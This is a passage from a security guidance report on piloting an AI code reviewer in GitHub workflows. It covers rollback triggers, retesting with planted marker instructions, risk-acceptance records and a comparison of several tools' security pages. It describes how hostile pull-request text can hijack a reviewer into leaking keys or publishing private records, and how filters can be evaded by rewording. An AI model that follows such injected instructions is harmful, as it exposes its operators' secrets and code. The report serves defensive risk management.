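- a review starts that no permitted person or rule started
- the agent does something that a permission limit should have blocked
- a vendor or researcher discloses an unfixed flaw in a control that the company relies on.

They return it to the previous stage if:

- hostile text changes a review but gets no further
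- several hostile pull requests arrive within a few days
- somebody steals a listed contributor's account
- spending or the number of runs rises and nobody can explain why
- engineers fall so far behind that they start approving changes without reading them.

Moving back from stage 2 means the reviewer stops reading the library altogether. Any engineer can switch the reviewer off or move it back without asking. To move it forward again, the person responsible for releases has to know what went wrong and see the relevant test pass.

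### When to test again

A test result describes one configuration on one day, so certain changes should trigger new tests even if nothing has gone wrong.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, or a new rule about which model answers | All 300 marker instructions, with at least half of them rewritten |
| New tool for the agent | Secrets, network and tokens, using that tool, then the marker instructions |
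| New permission or secret | All permission tests, after the assessor has agreed to the change |
| New version of the action or hosted app | All permission tests, then a sample of marker instructions |
| New disclosure about this tool or a similar one | The control that failed there, even if the vendor says it has fixed the flaw |

Fable 5.2 came out about ten weeks after Fable 5.1, so a team that always uses the newest model could run the full set five times a year. The reviews are affordable at $360 each time, but writing new instructions also takes an engineer's time. The company could reasonably skip some releases and stay on a model it has tested for as long as the vendor supports it.

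A vendor can change how a model behaves without changing its version number. Gray Swan found that some of its Claude 5 results labelled "without thinking" came from models that had been reasoning, because Anthropic had changed a default in its programming interface. Fixing the action to a commit ID doesn't prevent this, since the model and its defaults are on the vendor's machines. The company should set every important option explicitly and run 30 different marker instructions each month. If the success rate had risen to 10 per cent, at least one of the 30 would succeed about 96 per cent of the time. A smaller rise could easily go unnoticed until the next full test.

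### The case for never letting everyone start it

The invented company would gain very little from stage 4. At stage 2, its engineers would spend about 10 hours in 90 days starting reviews and writing summaries, even if all 200 changes to the library were reviewed. Full automation would save them less than an hour a week in total, but they would have to build and test a new workflow, watch it more closely and let anyone try to attack it at any time.

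Strangers could also stop the reviews without breaking any control. At $1.19 a review, 126 pull requests would use up the $150 monthly limit, and honest contributors would get no reviews until the next month. A per-account limit helps against a single abusive account but not against a group of stolen or fake ones.

A large project might decide differently. If it received 2,000 outside changes a week, spending three minutes on each would take 100 hours, and contributors might wait days for a first response. If every permission limit held, the remaining harm would be misleading comments and a capped bill, which a busy project might accept. It could reduce the risk further by giving strangers only the simpler reviewer, a model without tools, and keeping the full agent for runs that a maintainer starts.

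For a library with 16 pull requests a week, stage 2 can be permanent. Stage 3 is worth considering only if a few well-known outsiders contribute so often that starting their reviews by hand becomes a burden, and by then the company might prefer to give those people write access.

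## Recording the decision so that it can be checked and reopened

Suppose an engineer joins the invented company in July 2027 and finds an AI reviewer running on the public library. The workflow file won't show whether the reviewer passed every test first or somebody just copied the file over. The engineer needs a record of who accepted which risks, for how long and on what conditions.

### What the record has to contain

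| Field | What to write | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The repositories by name, and the tool's configuration | Someone extends the tool and assumes that the decision covers it |
| Contributors | Whose changes the model may read | "Trusted" gradually comes to include contractors and bots |
| Permissions | Every token, secret, tool and network address within the reviewer's reach | Nobody notices when an update adds another |
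| Accepted risks | What could happen, and why that is tolerable for now | A reader can't tell a considered risk from an overlooked one |
| Compensating controls | Each safeguard, and the setting that enforces it | A safeguard lapses and nobody knows that the decision relied on it |
| Person accepting | Name, role and date | The person who wanted the tool ends up approving it |
| Expiry | The day the tool stops unless someone renews the decision | The pilot becomes permanent |
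| Reopening conditions | Events that end the acceptance early | The team relies on a decision about a tool that has since changed |
| Hardening owed | Each missing control, with an owner and a date | The tool expands and the controls never arrive |

The record should describe the AI reviewer's permissions in as much detail as those of a new employee's account. CNCF's *Shadow AI in CI/CD* (2026) describes a tool-calling AI system as a new non-human identity, with its own permissions and place in the threat model.

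"Prompt injection" is too vague to record as an accepted risk. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) says a complete description covers the source of the uncertainty, the conditions that make the event possible, the resources affected and the expected result. For the private service, the description might be: "An engineer pastes in a stranger's text, the reviewer follows instructions in it and reveals the model key, and someone spends up to the key's monthly limit." The head of engineering can decide whether to accept that risk, and an engineer can check whether the limit exists.

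NIST lists four responses to a risk: accept, transfer, mitigate and avoid. An accepted risk needs no further action except monitoring, which fits the private service. The company is avoiding the library's risk by not using the tool there, and will have to mitigate that risk before it does. If the record marked the whole project "accepted", the hardening could be forgotten, because people don't usually schedule work on accepted risks.

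The decision needs an expiry date even if its reopening conditions are good, because people don't notice every change. There should also be few conditions. At its recent pace, Anthropic will probably release at least one new model during a 90-day pilot. If every release reopened the decision, the head of engineering would soon be renewing it without reading it. A new model should reopen the decision only if it fails a test.

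### Where teams keep these records

| Place | Who can see it | Who updates it | How it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tracking issue, as at Kubernetes | Anyone | The tool's sponsor and the administrators | Someone closes it once the tool is on, and later changes happen elsewhere |
| Architecture decision record | Anyone who can read the repository | Engineers, through a pull request | The text stays the same while the tool changes |
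| Risk register | Usually managers and security staff | The owner of each risk | The engineers who change the settings never open it |
| Security page in the repository | Anyone who can read the repository | The maintainers | Nobody compares the described controls with the real settings |
| Remediation plan | The system's owner and its assessors | Whoever owns each task | The owner keeps moving the dates |

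An architecture decision record (ADR) is a short document that explains a technical choice and its consequences. GitHub's *Why Write ADRs* recommends them mainly to help future readers. An ADR suits this decision, but engineers tend to fill ADRs with engineering drawbacks.

Azure's *ADR-014* (2025), for instance, records a decision to let AI write pull request descriptions and sort vulnerability scan results. It lists four drawbacks: dependence on API keys, reliance on one provider, cost and maintenance. It doesn't list hostile text, although the model reads up to 20,000 lines of changes from another project. The record also has no risk owner or review date. In *ADR 009*, a solo developer adopts CodeRabbit and lists noise and lock-in as its disadvantages. Those may well be the main drawbacks for one person with a personal site, but a later reader can't tell whether the developer considered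 what the tool could access.

The US Department of Defense's *Architectural Decision Record (ADR)*, on Code.mil, is a better template. It has space for safeguards, known risks, a fallback plan and a review timetable, such as every six months or whenever the model changes. It still has no field for recording whose text the model reads, and its examples of known risks are latency, vendor lock-in and poor observability.

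A risk register has the opposite weakness. NIST's template has 12 fields, including the likelihood, impact, response and owner of each risk, but none for an expiry date. NIST puts dates, such as the next assessment date, in a separate, more detailed record, so a company that copied only the template would record who owns each accepted risk but not when the acceptance expires.

The remediation plan covers the hardening work. NIST's *Plan of Action and Milestones* defines it as a document listing tasks, the resources they need, milestones and completion dates. CSF Tools' *03.12.02*, which reproduces a related NIST requirement, adds that the organisation must update the plan after assessments, audits and continuous monitoring. The plan records what the company will fix, but has no obvious place to record why the company can accept the other risks in the meantime.

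A firm of 12 needs only one file to record the decision, kept beside the workflow in the private repository, and an open issue for each unfinished task. Git keeps every earlier version of the file, and a branch rule can require the head of engineering to approve any change to it. A larger company would also want a row in its risk register, but the row should link to the file rather than repeat it, because two copies soon diverge.

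When a decision changes, the team should write a new record and mark the old one as superseded. S4U Methodology recommends changing only the old record's status line. The original reasons then remain readable, even if they turned out to be wrong.

### What Grippy and Hive disclose

Few public records list the accepted risks of an AI code reviewer, and none seems to also include who accepted them and an expiry date. Seetharaman's thread about CodeRabbit comes closer than most because it includes the tool's scope and permissions. But it ends the day after the tool went live, with no result from the trial. Nobody in the thread reconciled the vendor's assurance about editing comments with what CodeRabbit had already done to a colleague's description.

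Security pages are more common. Grippy's *Security Model* covers an AI reviewer that runs in a project's own GitHub workflows, and much of it is easy to check. It lists each workflow's permissions, what data goes to the model, what stays on the runner and what Grippy posts. The developers have also written 44 hostile tests in nine groups, each aimed at a particular defence.

The page lists no accepted risks, owner or expiry date, and its planned improvements have no deadlines. Readers have to find the residual risk in details such as the network monitor, which records outgoing connections but doesn't block them. Grippy also keeps an index of the code in a cache between runs. The developers list this under data that stays local, but don't discuss whether a hijacked run could alter the cache for a later one, which is how Cline's isolation failed. They do acknowledge that a compromise of the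 text-cleaning library, which is used throughout the program, would weaken several defences at once.

Some of the developers' claims are too strong, such as the claim that nothing, including prompt injection, can override Grippy's 12 standing rules. Ordinary software enforces a few of these rules, such as the lack of write access to code, but others, such as honesty about severity, are instructions in the prompt that the model may not follow.

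A team that installs Grippy can't use this page as its own record. Grippy's separate security policy treats incorrect findings as a quality issue and excludes them from its scope. This is a sensible way to sort vulnerability reports, but a project that makes merging depend on Grippy's check has to decide whether to accept the risk of a wrong verdict. The team also has to record which profile it uses, because Grippy's fixed security rules don't run under the "general" profile.

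Hive, part of the KubeStellar project, runs fleets of AI agents that file issues, write and review code and, at the highest settings, merge it. *Add KubeStellar Hive security self-assessment*, which clubanderson submitted to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) on 27 August 2026, describes Hive's security. It uses CNCF TAG Security's *Self-assessment* template, which helps projects find gaps and prepare security documentation for users.

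Unlike Grippy's page, the Hive document plainly lists weaknesses. If the scanner that looks for prompt injection fails, Hive processes the unscanned text by default. Agents share a container and may hold credentials that can change code. The project has one maintainer to respond to security problems, and no outside firm has audited it. clubanderson explains the scanner's default as a deliberate choice of availability over security, so readers can see both the risk and the reason for accepting it. But the document sets no date for reviewing either that default or the reliance on a single maintainer.

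A CNCF reviewer, Justin Cappos, asked for more work before merging it. He wanted to know what somebody who deploys Hive should worry about, and whether anyone had attacked the scanner to see how well it works. He replied "Why not mitigate it?" to the statement that a single maintainer was the largest institutional risk. A record that names a risk without answering that question documents the risk more than a decision about it.

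Cappos also suspected that a language model had written parts of the document. The document lists several questions whose answers are not in the repository, such as whether the project plans to start enforcing its list of required approvers. Only the maintainer can decide that. A model can draft a description of the permissions and controls from the settings, but the person accepting the risk has to supply the reasons.

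The document also shows how quickly a record goes out of date. It said that Hive had not pursued a best-practices badge from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). OpenSSF's *hive* now shows the badge as passing, and part of that entry dates from the same day as the self-assessment.

Extra CODEOWNERS's *Threat model* is a better pattern to copy. The software checks whether the right people have approved a change, and can count reviews by chosen apps. The threat model pairs each threat with a control and the risk that remains. One remaining risk is that an attacker who takes over a trusted app can still approve changes in the areas the operator has delegated to it. Operators can switch off the built-in protection for sensitive files, but the developers tell them to record the exception's owner, reason, compensating control and expiry.

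### The invented company's record

The company's file begins with the terms of the decision.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Ruth Calder, head of engineering, accepts the risks below from 13 January to 12 April 2027. Signed 8 January 2027 |
| People | Joanna Reid owns the pilot and Karl Brandt is her deputy. Peter Lindqvist assessed the tool and has no objection |
| Scope | The private service's repository only. The workflow skips changes to outside packages |
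| Contributors | The 12 engineers. No contractors, bots or forks |
| Permissions | Reads this repository and posts comments. Cannot approve, merge or push. Holds one secret, a model key made for the pilot, and can connect only to the model vendor |
| Main compensating control | The branch rules require an engineer's approval for every change |
| Expiry | The workflow's date check stops reviews after 12 April. Reid deletes the key on 13 April and reports by 20 April. Continuing requires a new record |
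| Stop at once if | A key appears in a log or comment, or the tool does something its permissions should prevent. Any engineer may disable it |
| Reopen if | Anyone else gets write access, the tool needs a new permission or secret, the vendor changes its terms, a flaw affects a control listed here, or someone finds hostile text in a pull request |
| Public library | Excluded, including the engineers' own changes. Amir Haddad, who is responsible for its releases, decides whether to admit the reviewer once the team has finished the tasks below |

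It then lists the seven risks.

| Accepted risk | Why it is acceptable for 90 days | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted text hijacks the reviewer | The tool can only comment | An engineer reads every change |
| The reviewer reveals the model key | The key gives access to nothing else | $300 monthly limit, and Reid or Brandt can revoke it within minutes |
| The vendor mishandles the code | Customer contracts allow its use, and the terms limit storage and reuse | None once the code has left |
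| The tool misses a bug | Engineers review as thoroughly as before | Human approval, existing tests and scanners |
| The tool raises a false alarm | It mostly costs time | Engineers may dismiss comments and must test suggested fixes |
| Reviews cost too much | The expected cost is $650 | The vendor refuses requests above the monthly limit |
| The tool is unavailable | Merging does not wait for it | Ordinary review |

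The last part is the remediation plan for the library.

| Owed before the reviewer reads the library | Owner | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that need no stored token and share no cache or runner with the reviewer | Haddad | 26 March |
| A workflow that only engineers can start, with a read-only review job, a protected model key and a separate posting job that checks the findings | Reid | 30 April |
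| A pass on every permission test in a public copy of the library | Lindqvist | 28 May |

Each task needs about three days of its owner's time, which Calder has agreed to. After the tasks are finished, Haddad still has to sign a separate record before the reviewer is admitted, because the library's users would bear much of the loss.

The entries are specific enough that an outsider could check them in perhaps half an hour by reading the workflow's token permissions and date check, comparing the people with write access against the 12 names, listing the secrets available to the job, and trying to merge a test change without approval. The check would also show that the pilot falls across four calendar months, so the $300 monthly limit allows a total bill of $1,200, well above the expected $650. Calder should accept the larger figure or tell Reid to lower the limit.

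The condition about hostile text tests the company's assumption that only 1 in 2,000 pull requests to the private service is hostile. One hostile pull request wouldn't disprove this, but Calder should re-examine the assumption before the pilot continues.

### How the record and the settings drift apart

The easiest failure to spot is a temporary risk acceptance with no end date, recorded only as "for now" or "until we fix it". A subtler one is an expiry date that someone has moved without adding a new reason. GitLab's *Security and Technology Policy Exception Process* requires a review of each exception as its expiry approaches, and a new request and approval for any extension.

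FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, requires providers to label a vulnerability as accepted if they haven't fully dealt with it, or won't, within 192 days of evaluating it (*Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting*, 2026). This stops a provider from describing an old flaw as work in progress for years. But the provider then has to explain only why it accepted the vulnerability. It no longer has to estimate when it will next reduce the danger, and it never has to name the person who accepted it. A company that borrows the 192-day rule should require both the estimate and the name.

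In other cases the record is complete but the settings don't match it. Hive's repository had a file naming the people who should approve changes to particular code, but its branch rules didn't require their approval. Protection can also depend on how someone installs a tool. *Security Model*, the documentation for another AI review tool, says that Claude Code enforces the separation between the tool's agents, but that in the code editor Cursor the same security model is only advisory. The sign of this failure is a rule that nobody can match to a setting. The best check is to try to break the rule from an account it should stop.

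A written reason is less likely to go out of date if it sits next to the setting it explains. In a workflow file hosted by Pigweed, an open-source project for embedded software, a comment explains that only the repository's owner, members and collaborators may call Claude, so that strangers' comments never give a job access to secrets. The condition that enforces this is on the next line, so anyone who edits it will see the reason. The condition relies on the author association label, which doesn't show actual write access, but the comment also notes that the action has its own check.

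While an operator has the built-in protection switched off, Extra CODEOWNERS gives a high-severity warning every time it starts and reports the exception continuously in its monitoring data, so the exception is hard to forget. The invented company could do something similar by having the review job print the expiry date at the end of each comment.

The third failure is a tool that reaches a new repository under an old assessment. Some organisations allow this deliberately, as Kubernetes does for a tool it has already approved. It can also happen without a decision, because when an administrator installs a GitHub app on all of an organisation's repositories, GitHub includes any created later. Reid should therefore select repositories by name when she installs an app. Once a month, she can also search every workflow file for the reviewer's name and check the results against the record to find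 repositories where nobody accepted the reviewer.

### What to publish and what to keep private

The company's contributors and users can fairly expect to know how it uses an AI reviewer on the library, but an attacker could learn from a list of missing controls with due dates how long each weakness will last. FedRAMP requires cloud providers to give the parties concerned enough information to make decisions about risk, while withholding details that would probably lead to exploitation.

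A control is generally safe to describe publicly if it still works when an attacker knows about it. A team can safely publish that a job has a read-only token, because knowing this doesn't help anyone push code. Describing a filter, however, can help an attacker get around it. Grippy's page lists the seven kinds of phrase that its filter replaces, so an attacker can word an instruction another way. Removing the list would do little to prevent this, because the filter's code is also public.

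Hive's developers had a better reason to publish a weakness than the invented company has. Anyone running Hive needs to know that the scanner fails open to decide whether to change the default, although an attacker who learns this might try to make the scanner fail. The invented company distributes a library, not its review system, so its users don't need the equivalent details.

The company should split the record as follows.

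| Public, in the library's security page | Private, in the service's repository |
|---|---|
| Whether an AI tool reads pull requests, and which vendor receives them | Missing controls and their due dates |
| That an engineer reads and approves every change | Hostile instructions that worked in tests |
| What the tool can and cannot do | Alert thresholds and the location of dummy secrets |
| How to report a vulnerability | Spending limits and the names of people who can revoke keys |

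During the pilot, the public entry can be two sentences: "We do not use an AI reviewer on this library. An engineer reads and approves every change." If Haddad later allows the reviewer, he should update the page before the first run, so that contributors know their code will go to a model vendor. GitLab similarly explains its risk process publicly in its *Security and Technology Operational Risk Management (STORM) Program & Procedures* but keeps its examples of company-wide risks internal.

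The library reviewer must also have no access to the private record. If an engineer stored the record in the library's repository or gave the reviewer a token for the private repository, a successful injection could make the reviewer publish the company's list of weaknesses in a comment.
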